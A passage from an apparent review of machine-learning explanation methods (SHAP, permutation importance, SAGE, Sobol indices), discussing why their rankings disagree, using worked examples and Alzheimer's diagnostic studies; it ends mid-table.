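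The same reasoning applies to the scorecard when the diagnosis depends only on failed recall. A small hippocampus has an average fitted weight of 0.25 and ApoE4 has a fitted weight of 0.10, but their true weights are zero, so they change the score without making it more accurate.

### Output or loss, one feature or every subset

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effect. Interventional SHAP and permutation importance remove features in much the same way, by substituting values from other people. They differ in the other two choices, and combining their options for these choices gives four types of global importance.

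| | Remove one feature from the full set | Average over all subsets of features |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the model's output** | Total Sobol index | Mean absolute SHAP |
| **Effect on the model's loss** | Permutation importance | SAGE |

The total Sobol index comes from a branch of statistics that studies how a function's output varies with its inputs. For independent features, it measures how much of the variance in the output involves a feature, alone or in combination with others. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) applies Shapley values to the model's loss.

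The column matters when features interact. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, illustrate this with the function *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where the features are independent and average zero. Removing *x*₁ from the full set removes both products. A Shapley value divides each product equally among the features in it, so *x*₁ gets half of the first product and a third of the second.

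Mean absolute SHAP measures changes in a model's output, while permutation importance measures changes in its loss, and the two methods also treat combinations of features differently. Calculating SAGE or the total Sobol index for the same model can show which difference is responsible when their rankings disagree. If SAGE ranks the features in the same order as permutation importance, the disagreement with SHAP probably comes from measuring the loss instead of the output. If SAGE's ranking matches SHAP's, the treatment of combinations is a more likely cause.

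### SAGE: Shapley values for the loss

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. As in SHAP, the features are players in a game, but the group's earnings are the improvement in the model's predictions:

v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))]

Here f_S is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, and f_∅ is its average output when none are. L is the loss and Y is the true outcome. The usual Shapley formula divides the total improvement among the features. Calculating SHAP values for each person's loss, instead of the model's output, and averaging them with their signs gives the same result. A positive value means the feature improved the predictions, and a negative value means it made them worse.

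The next table shows all four measures for the scorecard, where the diagnosis again depends only on failed recall. The loss is the squared difference between the score and the diagnosis, which is 1 for AD and 0 otherwise.

| Feature | Total Sobol index | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed recall | 0.051 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.174 |
| Small hippocampus | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.016 |
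| ApoE4 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.0025 |

The two measures based on output rank the hippocampus above ApoE4 and give both positive importance. Neither measure based on loss gives them any positive importance. In this example, the disagreement between SHAP and permutation importance therefore comes almost entirely from the choice between output and loss. (The two values of 0.225 for failed recall match by coincidence.)

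The SAGE values add up to 0.156, which is how much the scorecard reduces the squared error compared with giving everyone the average score.

The negative SAGE values show how the two loss-based measures differ. Shuffling hippocampal size replaces one irrelevant influence on the score with another of equal magnitude, so the error stays the same. SAGE averages that influence away when the feature is absent, so the error falls. In the linear model, a feature's SAGE value is *b*(2*t* − *b*)σ², which equals *t*²σ² for a correctly fitted feature and −*b*²σ² for one with no real effect. When the fitted and true weights have the same sign, permutation importance is positive, but the SAGE value is negative if the fitted weight is more than twice the true one.

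SAGE can therefore reveal errors in the data that the other two methods do not show. Covert and colleagues trained a model on a bank's marketing records, then altered one feature at a time in the test data. Adding one to every month, or recording the length of phone calls in seconds instead of minutes, made the model less accurate and visibly changed the altered feature's SAGE value.

The linear model shows why this could be useful for brain measurements. Suppose a clinic records a length in millimetres but the model takes centimetres, so every value is ten times too large. If the feature's fitted weight, true weight and standard deviation were all 1 before the error, the measures change as follows.

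| Measure | Correct units | Wrong units |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 20 |
| SAGE | 1 | −80 |

SHAP and permutation importance both make the faulty column look ten times more important. Only SAGE shows that the column is ruining the predictions. The changes would be smaller in a classifier, because its probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0.

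### How much SAGE adds in practice

Covert and colleagues compared SAGE with permutation importance and three other loss-based methods on five datasets. They trained new models on thousands of random subsets of features, then checked whether the total importance of the features in a subset predicted how well its model performed. The correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance on the bank data, and 0.861 and 0.858 on the data for predicting breast cancer subtypes from gene activity. On a credit dataset, permutation importance did slightly better. SAGE's averaging over all subsets of features therefore made little difference in this test. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP, so it doesn't show how much measuring loss instead of output helps.

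SAGE takes more computing than permutation importance because it has to sample many subsets. However, calculating loss-based SHAP values for each person and averaging them needed 100 to 10,000 times as many runs of the model as SAGE to reach the same result.

Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional averages but use interventional ones in their experiments, as Lundberg and Lee did for SHAP. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises SAGE for giving importance to features that the model doesn't use but that are correlated with features that matter. It adds that most features receive some importance, which makes the list of important ones too long to be useful.

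A high SAGE value alone also doesn't justify keeping a feature in a smaller model. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the properties that define Shapley values don't lead to a good choice of features. A clinic that wants to drop some of its tests would learn more from retraining the model without them.

### When the two questions have the same answer

Measures based on output and loss can agree. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE values equal Shapley values for the output's variance if the loss is the squared error and the model predicts the true average outcome for every combination of features. For a linear model, this means that *b* equals *t* for every feature.

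The scorecard meets this condition if its probabilities are correct. Permutation importance, measured by squared error, is then 0.1025 for recall, 0.0325 for the hippocampus and 0.005 for ApoE4. These values are exactly twice the total Sobol indices. Mean absolute SHAP has a different scale but ranks the three features in the same order.

A difference between output-based and loss-based importance can therefore be a sign that the model has learned something wrong. It isn't proof, because mean absolute SHAP uses absolute values instead of variances and divides the effects of feature combinations among the individual features. Either can change the ranking even when the model is perfect.

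### Reading a disagreement

This table lists the main reasons the two methods rank features differently, with a check for each. It applies only if the difference in rank is larger than the variation between repeated runs and the permutation importance was computed on held-out data.

| SHAP | Permutation importance | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model overfitted the feature | Compute permutation importance on the training data too |
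| High | Low | Another feature carries the same information | Shuffle the related features together |
| High | Low | The feature changes probabilities but not diagnoses | Replace accuracy with log loss |
| Low | High | The feature has a large effect on a few people | Plot the individual SHAP values |
| Low | High | The feature acts mainly in combination with others | Compute SHAP interaction values |
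| Low | High | The model underuses the feature | Compare the model's errors with the feature's values |
| Low | High | Small changes move many people across the cutoff | Replace accuracy with log loss |

**High SHAP and low permutation importance.** Overfitting is the most serious of these causes, and comparing permutation importance in training and held-out data detects it. Linear regression shows why. It chooses its weights so that its errors in the training data are uncorrelated with every feature. Within those data, the fitted weight therefore looks like the true one, and permutation importance is 2*b*²σ² even for a useless feature. In new people, the useless feature's importance falls to about zero. If a feature's importance is low in both sets of data, overfitting is unlikely, and related features or the choice of metric are more likely causes.

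A rare feature with a strong effect can rank low by SHAP and high by permutation importance. Suppose a linear model has correctly learned the effects of delayed recall and a gene variant that 5% of people carry. Recall has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of magnitude 1, and the variant has a weight of 5.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Root-mean-square SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
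| Delayed recall | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Rare variant | 0.48 | 1.09 | 2.38 |

SHAP ranks recall first, but permutation importance ranks the variant first because the squared error gives extra weight to the large mistakes that shuffling causes in carriers. Researchers can test this explanation by squaring the SHAP values, averaging them and taking the square root. If the rankings then agree, as they do here, the original rankings differed only because the two methods average over people differently.

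Combinations of features can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that three features each equal 1 or −1, and the model adds their product to its prediction. A fourth feature, also 1 or −1, adds or subtracts 0.5. Each feature in the product has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.33, below the fourth feature's 0.5. But shuffling any one of the three randomizes the whole product, so if the model is correct, each has a permutation importance of 2, compared with 0.5 for the fourth. In a model of California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income by itself had almost no effect on the variance of the output, but had a strong effect in combination with other features, particularly latitude and longitude.

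Underuse can occur when a penalty shrinks a regression's coefficients. Suppose two standardised features have fitted weights of 0.4 and 0.3 but true weights of 0.4 and 0.8. SHAP ranks the first feature higher, while permutation importance ranks the second higher, with values of 0.32 and 0.48. A researcher can detect underuse by fitting a line that predicts the model's errors in held-out data from a feature's values. For independent features in a linear model, the slope of this line is the true weight minus the fitted weight (*t* − *b*), which is 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. The same check can detect overfitting, because the slope then has the opposite sign to the fitted weight.

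For a classifier, the error can be defined as the diagnosis, coded as 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. The slope no longer has an exact interpretation, but a clear trend still means the model makes avoidable mistakes related to that feature.

### Matching the method to the question

Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has several biomarkers and a disease outcome. The doctor might have three different questions:

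- Is this biomarker associated with the disease at all?
- Does measuring it improve the prediction when all the other biomarkers are available?
- Can a particular group of other biomarkers replace it?

They point out that no single importance score can answer more than one of these questions. For the first, they suggest training a model on that biomarker alone or running an ordinary statistical test of association. For the second, one option is to retrain the model without the biomarker and compare the losses. For the third, the doctor can train one model on the replacement group and another on the same group plus the biomarker.

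Permutation importance does not fully answer any of the three questions. A model might rely on a feature that is unrelated to the disease by itself. In one of Ewald and colleagues' examples, the outcome occurs when exactly one of two independent features is present. Knowing either feature alone doesn't improve the prediction, but a model that uses both is always right, and shuffling either one makes its predictions no better than chance.

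They want to learn about the process that generated the data, so they leave mean absolute SHAP out of their recommendations because its definition doesn't involve the true outcome. SHAP is better suited to questions about the model itself. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a classifier's output depends on patients' ApoE4 status, perhaps because some patients have not agreed to the use of their genetic data. Permutation importance could be zero even if the gene changed many patients' predicted risk, as it does in the scorecard.

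Loss-based methods can also disagree with one another. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from features such as the weather and the season, and it explained 90% of the variance in test data. Permutation importance and the method that retrains the model without each feature shared four of their top six features but ranked them differently. Knowing that both methods measure loss is therefore not enough to interpret their results.

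Researchers also need to decide whether they want to measure a feature's importance to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm, or to the real relationship between features and outcome, a distinction drawn by Burk and colleagues. A hospital checking a classifier it has bought needs to know which features matter to that model. A team deciding which tests to include when it trains its next classifier needs to know which features matter to the learning algorithm, which means repeating the training on different samples. Someone studying the disease needs to know which features matter to the real relationship, which requires a model close to the best possible one. SHAP and permutation importance, as most software computes them, describe one fitted model.

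### Papers that never state a question

An objection to this view is that most clinical papers don't state which question their importance ranking is meant to answer. If the researchers had no particular question in mind, a reader can't resolve a disagreement between SHAP and permutation importance by working out which method suited the question.

The evidence for this objection is indirect. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners from industry and science chose between explanation methods and gave their reasons. Most relied on superficial criteria, such as the year a method was published or whether its results matched their intuition. The study was not specifically about medicine, but Guillén and Frias-Martinez's two conflicting descriptions of "feature importance" show that the problem can occur in Alzheimer's research.

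Defenders of the view can reply that the formula determines what a ranking measures, whatever the researchers intended. A chart of mean absolute SHAP values describes the model's output, even if the caption doesn't mention output. Readers can therefore check whether the conclusion matches the calculation. Such a chart can support the conclusion that hippocampal volume changes this model's predicted risk more than any other feature, but concluding that it contributes most to diagnostic accuracy requires a measure based on loss.

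This reply works less well when the paper doesn't specify the calculation. A reader who doesn't know the loss, the background data or whether the researchers used held-out data can't reconstruct the question. Fumagalli and colleagues propose four questions that would supply part of this information:

1. Does the explanation concern one person or the model's general behaviour?
2. Does it concern single features, groups of features or interactions?
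3. How far should it take account of the way features vary together?
4. Should it count combinations of features fully, partly or not at all?

For a global explanation, researchers would also have to say whether they are measuring the features' effect on the model's output or on its loss. The answers would fit in two or three sentences of a methods section.

A harder problem is that researchers could use "they answer different questions" to excuse any disagreement after the fact. The claim is testable only if it predicts something about the particular model. For example, if a researcher attributes a feature's high SHAP rank and low permutation rank to overfitting, the feature's permutation importance should be much higher in the training data than in the test data. If it isn't, and the other checks also find nothing, the researcher has not explained the disagreement.

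## The view that neither ranking should be relied on in medicine

Some researchers think doctors shouldn't rely on either ranking. If both methods can mislead, agreement between them proves little, and knowing what each one calculates doesn't help a doctor who needs to know something else. Most of their objections concern SHAP, but some also apply to permutation importance. They would rather use models simple enough to understand directly, or judge a model by how well it performs on new patients.

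### How practitioners handle disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 usually applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To judge disagreement, they compared which features came first, in what order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought the importance values themselves were not comparable between methods.

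The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. Two are Spearman's rho and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. The other four are the share of top-*k* features that appear in both methods' lists, and the shares that also have the same rank, the same sign, or both. In the earlier invented example of five features, the top-three lists have two features in common (0.67), but only delayed recall has the same rank in both (0.33). The two measures that use signs can't compare SHAP with permutation importance, which doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk.

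Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on datasets of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods were Kernel SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour near one case) and four that measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. For a neural network that classified the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more about the loan applicants, who were described by 20 features, compared with seven for the defendants. On photographs divided into regions, however, Kernel SHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90.

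In a separate user study, 25 people from universities and companies compared explanations of the same prediction. When they preferred one, the most common reasons were that the method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%) and that the explanation matched their intuition (32%). Krishna and colleagues report that, of the 14 participants who had met disagreement in their own work, 12 (86%) either relied on arbitrary personal rules of thumb (seven) or had no solution (five). The other two used another measure, such as how faithfully an explanation matches the model.

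The study is only indirect evidence about Alzheimer's classifiers because it covered explanations of single predictions and left out permutation importance, and its interviewees worked in technology and finance, not medicine. *Signal or noise?* reports a related problem in a medical setting. Its neural networks all classified electrocardiograms well, but the attributions of networks that differed only in their random seeds had an average correlation of just 0.52.

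### Equal credit for unequal values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the mathematical properties of Shapley values don't make them good explanations. In one of their examples, a model multiplies independent features that each average zero. Suppose there are two features and a patient has values of 4 and 1, so the output is 4. If either feature is absent, the average output is zero, so SHAP splits the output equally and gives each feature 2.

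Equal shares are defensible because the output depends on having both values. But they don't show that the first value is much more unusual than the second, or what would happen if a value changed. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the output from 4 to 5, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 8.

Kumar and colleagues also see no satisfactory way to fill in absent features. Conditional SHAP can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, and interventional SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that can't occur. Bloch and Friedrich's tables, for instance, included the sum, difference and ratio of each left-right pair of brain volumes. The sum and difference determine the ratio, so replacing only the ratio, or shuffling it for permutation importance, produces values that no brain could have.

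Someone could exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally among real people but behaved differently on the artificial rows that Kernel SHAP creates. The explanations made the models look fair.

### Credit for features that can't change the prediction

Marques-Silva and Huang base their objection on logic. They look for the smallest sets of a patient's values that guarantee the prediction, whatever the other values are. A feature that appears in none of these sets is irrelevant to that prediction.

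*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. The following version converts its outputs to probabilities and adds clinical labels. Each row covers a quarter of the population.

| Recall | Hippocampus | Predicted risk | SHAP value of recall | SHAP value of hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Small | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
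| Failed | Normal | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Passed | Small | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Passed | Normal | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

For a patient in the first row, failed recall sets the risk at 0.7 whatever the size of the hippocampus. Yet SHAP gives recall a value of zero and the hippocampus 0.1. The zero is the average of two opposite effects. Learning that the patient failed recall raises the expected risk from 0.6 to 0.7 if nothing else is known, but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.7 if the small hippocampus is already known.

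The problem is less serious for global rankings. Mean absolute SHAP over all four rows is 0.10 for recall and 0.20 for the hippocampus. If the predicted risks are correct, permutation importance measured by squared error is 0.10 for recall and 0.16 for the hippocampus, so both methods rank the hippocampus first.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how common such cases are across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero SHAP value for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. These percentages overstate how often individual predictions are affected, because a function is counted even if only one of its 16 possible inputs has the problem. The misranking occurred 105,184 times among about 1.05 million inputs,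 so it affected at most about 10% of them. Most of these functions also differ greatly from a classifier trained on patients.

Létoffé and colleagues would keep the Shapley formula but change the payoff to 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. For the patient in the first row, recall would then receive 1 and the hippocampus 0. On ten tabular datasets, they compared the top five features under this payoff with those from ordinary SHAP. The average overlap score, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for the datasets at the upper end.

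Their alternative is also harder to apply to a predicted risk than to a yes-or-no diagnosis. Almost any feature can slightly change the probability that a forest predicts, so researchers have to decide how large a change must be to count.

### Identical attributions, opposite behaviour

A patient or doctor may want to know how the predicted risk would change if one measurement were slightly different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can't reliably show this for flexible models.

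Suppose three models use only a recall score. The patient scores 5, and the four people in the background data score 4, 6, 8 and 10.

| Recall score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 (the patient) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Average of background** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Patient's SHAP value** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

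Remembering one more item would lower the risk in Model 1, raise it in Model 2 and leave it unchanged in Model 3. The SHAP value is 0.2 in all three. Requiring that a better score never raise the risk would rule out Model 2, but the SHAP value still wouldn't show whether the model was Model 1 or Model 3.

The theorem covers any method whose attributions have two properties. They add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, and if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each attribution depends only on its own feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. If a test uses only these attributions to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, its sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 1 in the worst case, which is no better than random guessing.

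The result doesn't apply to every model. SHAP recovers the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and the proof assumes a class of models flexible enough to include many functions whose slope changes away from the patient's values. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and methods that measure local sensitivity sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets.

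Instead, they recommend running the model again with the changed value. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which the output is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms, if the model's output can't change too abruptly. For a single recall score, a doctor could simply try the neighbouring values.

### A feature unrelated to the disease

*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that both SHAP and permutation importance can also assign importance to a feature that has no association with the diagnosis. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, helps the model by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

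Head size could act as a suppressor in MRI data. Suppose that hippocampal volume is 4 cubic centimetres in healthy people with large heads and 3 in healthy people with small heads, and that Alzheimer's disease reduces it by 1 in both groups. If half of the people in each diagnostic group have large heads, head size alone is useless for diagnosis. But a volume of 3 could belong to a healthy person with a small head or a patient with a large one, so a model needs both features to diagnose everyone correctly.

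If the two diagnostic groups are the same size, shuffling head size lowers the model's accuracy from 1 to 0.75. SHAP credits head size even more clearly. When the model outputs 1 for the disease and 0 otherwise, SHAP assigns 0.375 to head size and only 0.125 to hippocampal volume for a patient with a large head.

These results show that the model uses head size and would be less accurate without it, but they mislead a reader who takes head size for a sign of the disease.

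### Replies from the defenders

Some of SHAP's defenders argue that an attribution and a logical test of relevance measure different things, so neither can refute the other. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that a value of zero for a decisive feature would mislead people under any interpretation. The defence is convincing only if readers know that zero can mean that opposite effects cancelled out, which a bar chart doesn't show.

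A more practical reply is that every tool has flaws. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post on the blog Mindful Modeler, criticises "explainability perfectionism", the belief that nobody should use a method until researchers have perfectly defined what it measures. The post accepts many of the objections to SHAP and permutation importance, but treats them mostly as guidance for future research. This position is reasonable for someone looking for errors in a model, who can check each suspicion against the data, but weaker for a doctor who has one patient and no way to check the explanation.

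Explanations based on changing a patient's values can also support a conventional ranking. *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment* used such explanations for a support vector machine that distinguished pairs of diagnostic groups. For each person in the test set, the researchers found an altered set of values that changed the model's diagnosis, then counted how often each feature had to change. The features that changed most often had already ranked highly. This is some evidence for the global ranking, but it doesn't show that each person's attributions were right.

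### Models that doctors can read

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, proposes basing important decisions on models that people can understand directly. She argues that a separate explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, since one that did would be the model itself. She also argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data are tables of meaningful features, as they are for most of the classifiers discussed here.

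One option is a generalised additive model, which works like logistic regression but replaces each feature's weight with a curve. The curve for a recall score, for example, can be steep in the middle of the range and flat at both ends. An explainable boosting machine builds these curves from many small trees, each using a single feature, and can add terms for selected pairs of features.

To explain a prediction, a doctor reads one number from each curve. Suppose the model starts at −0.4 on the log-odds scale. A patient's poor recall adds 0.9, a small hippocampus adds 0.4 and age subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. For a model without pair terms, interventional SHAP would give almost the same explanation, because each feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height.

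SHAP and permutation importance can still rank a readable model's features differently, because the model, like any other, can overfit a feature. Its curves show how it calculates the risk, but they don't show whether the calculation is right.

On Alzheimer's data, simple models have sometimes matched complex ones. In Lin and Fukuyama's study, a single decision tree was about as accurate as XGBoost and a neural network. Bloch and Friedrich's single tree also did well at separating CN from AD. But the inputs included scores closely tied to the diagnosis, which left little for a complex model to add. Predicting who will progress from MCI to dementia would be a harder test of Rudin's claim.

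Simple models don't always do as well as complex ones. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression on three non-medical tabular datasets. They didn't test additive models, which might have closed some of the gap.

### Readable models and arbitrary credit

Credit is also hard to divide between correlated features in readable models. If each person's standardised scores for immediate and delayed recall were identical, the three logistic regressions in this table would make the same predictions.

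| Model | Weight of immediate recall | Weight of delayed recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.8 in each case, so it doesn't favour any of them. When real scores are nearly identical, it often keeps whichever predicts slightly better in that sample and drops the other. A doctor reading the first model might conclude that delayed recall doesn't matter.

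*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. This is because two equally good models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it either contradicts one of them or leaves the two features tied.

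Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. The difficulty comes from explaining only one of many equally good models. Retraining with a new random seed reverses the order of two interchangeable features half the time. The researchers recommend averaging mean absolute SHAP over at least 25 models and reporting features as tied when the average can't separate them. A hospital that uses an explainable boosting machine would face the same choice between describing its own model exactly and giving a ranking that would stay the same after retraining.

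### Validation in place of explanation

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods can't reliably explain decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation, on held-out data and at other sites, as a more direct way to establish that a model is safe and effective. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

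Some of the Alzheimer's studies support this priority. Brima and colleagues' model did little better than chance at separating cognitively normal people from those with mild cognitive impairment in a second cohort. Its two explanations still agreed, so the failure showed up only in the test on new people. Most of the prediction studies in Vermeulen and colleagues' review included no such test.

However, validation doesn't show why a model failed. If one hospital records a brain volume in the wrong units, the AUC will fall, but a feature-by-feature measure such as SAGE can help find the faulty column. A good average result can also hide poor performance in a group that the validation data barely include, such as people over 90. Validation should come first, but explanations can still be useful to the people who build and maintain the model.

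### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Researchers can train a model to reduce the conflict between explanations instead of choosing one. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to produce similar attributions under two methods, Integrated Gradients and a simpler one that measures how sensitive the output is to small changes from the person's own values. A setting called λ controls how much weight agreement receives relative to accuracy.

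This worked on California housing data, where the two methods used in training put 96% of feature pairs in the same order on new cases, up from 87%. Agreement also improved between methods not used in training. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's sensitivity over slightly altered copies of a case, it rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The experiments did not include permutation importance.

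To check whether training for agreement had made the explanations meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one random column in its top five for 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. Choosing five features at random would include one more than 98% of the time. The agreement therefore did not come from the explanations losing their ability to distinguish useful features from useless ones.

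But this training changes the model, not the explanation methods. The networks became more nearly linear as λ increased, but linearity alone doesn't explain the gain in agreement, because making networks more linear in another way barely improved it. A more nearly linear model may also lose the effects of combinations of features. In the original scorecard, for instance, the best model without the combination of failed recall and a small hippocampus would give the patient a score of 0.775 instead of 0.80. If that combination reflects the disease, losing it would make the model worse, even if the explanations agreed more.

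Agreement could also rise without the explanations becoming more faithful, because the training goal measures only how closely the two explanations match, and they would match if both made the same mistake. Slack and colleagues' deceptive models show that someone can shape a model's explanations while hiding what drives its decisions about real people. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, and regard it as a sanity check. But passing that check is weaker evidence that the explanations are right when the model has been trained to pass it.

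## Correlated memory tests and brain volumes

Many features in Alzheimer's data carry overlapping information. People who do badly at immediate recall usually do badly at delayed recall too, and the hippocampus and amygdala tend to shrink together. This overlap makes it hard to say how important any one feature is. SHAP and permutation importance can both give misleading rankings when features are correlated, though not always in the same way.

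### Six models of progression from MCI

Bloch and Friedrich compared SHAP and permutation importance directly. They used ADNI data to train six types of model to tell stable from progressive MCI: a random forest, XGBoost, a decision tree, logistic regression, and support vector machines (SVMs) with a polynomial and a radial kernel. The inputs were MRI measurements and each person's age, sex, years of education, ApoE4 count, MMSE score and two story-recall scores.

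To limit correlation, the researchers first reduced the 152 MRI features by forward selection, which repeatedly adds whichever feature most improves accuracy on validation data and stops when no feature helps. This left each model with one to six MRI features. They then ranked each model's features by both methods and calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings. The last column of the table is calculated from tau and the number of features.

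| Model | Features | Tau between SHAP and permutation | Pairs of features in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 | 1.00 | None |
| Random forest | 12 | 0.82 | 6 of 66 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 0.73 | 6 of 45 |
| Polynomial SVM | 11 | 0.67 | 9 of 55 |
| Radial SVM | 11 | 0.53 | 13 of 55 |
| XGBoost | 13 | 0.41 | 23 of 78 |

The decision tree's perfect score is weak evidence that the two methods agree, because the tree used only three of its eight features: delayed recall, the ApoE4 count and one brain volume. Both methods give zero to a feature the tree never uses, so both automatically rank the other five in a tie for last. Two random orders of the remaining three would match one time in six. With the usual treatment of ties, even opposite orders of those three would give a tau of 0.67.

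The other values may be too high, because the training set made up about three-quarters of the 747 people used for the rankings. The 747 were the 719 ADNI participants with stable or progressive MCI and 28 people from AIBL. Both methods rank overfitted features high in training data, so they might have agreed less on new people.

Accuracy doesn't show which model's ranking to prefer. With the selected features, the six models correctly classified between 65% and 75% of the ADNI test participants. The decision tree and logistic regression both reached 74%, slightly above XGBoost and the random forest. Across all four diagnostic tasks, an overall test found differences between the types of model (p = 0.006), but no two types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

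The models reached these similar accuracies with different brain measurements. Forward selection chose the amygdala first for three models, the hippocampus for XGBoost, and other regions for the remaining two. The six models used 19 different MRI features in total, which is plausible if many of the volumes can substitute for one another.

The SHAP rankings of the random forest and XGBoost had a tau of 1, but Bloch and Friedrich could compare only the features that both models used, which were the seven that did not come from the MRI scan. The perfect correlation therefore does not show whether the models ranked the brain volumes similarly.

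### The models' own rankings and the computing time

The random forest's built-in importance agreed poorly with both methods. Its tau was 0.35 with SHAP and 0.45 with permutation importance, compared with 0.82 between those two. XGBoost's built-in importance, by contrast, had a tau of 0.82 with SHAP, twice the tau between SHAP and permutation importance for that model.

Correlation between features can make a forest's built-in importance ranking, based on impurity decrease, unreliable. In an example from *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), impurity decrease ranked the relevant features first when all features were independent or equally correlated, but ranked irrelevant features highest when some were more correlated than others.

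*A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment* found that impurity decrease highlighted a variant in the *APOE* gene when SHAP did not, although both methods picked out the main brain regions. The known biases don't predict this result for ApoE4, because impurity decrease usually favours features with many values and so should rank genes too low.

Across Bloch and Friedrich's six models, SHAP took 7 to 23 times as long to compute as permutation importance. For the random forest, SHAP took almost ten hours and permutation importance took 54 minutes. For logistic regression, SHAP took 48 minutes and permutation importance took 2. These times are for Kernel SHAP, and TreeSHAP would have been much faster for the tree-based models.

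### Merging 161 features into 79 groups

Bloch and Friedrich also trained the models on all 161 features, without forward selection. They clustered the features into 79 groups by rank correlation, with a threshold of 0.5. To measure a group's importance, they replaced or shuffled all of its features together.

Some of the groups make clinical sense. The two recall tests formed one, and the volumes of the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal gyrus, all in the medial temporal lobe, formed another. A third combined three neighbouring regions lower and further out in the temporal lobe. But 49 of the 79 groups simply paired a region's left-right difference with its left-right ratio, and one combined head size with sex.

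| Model | Tau | First by SHAP | First by permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
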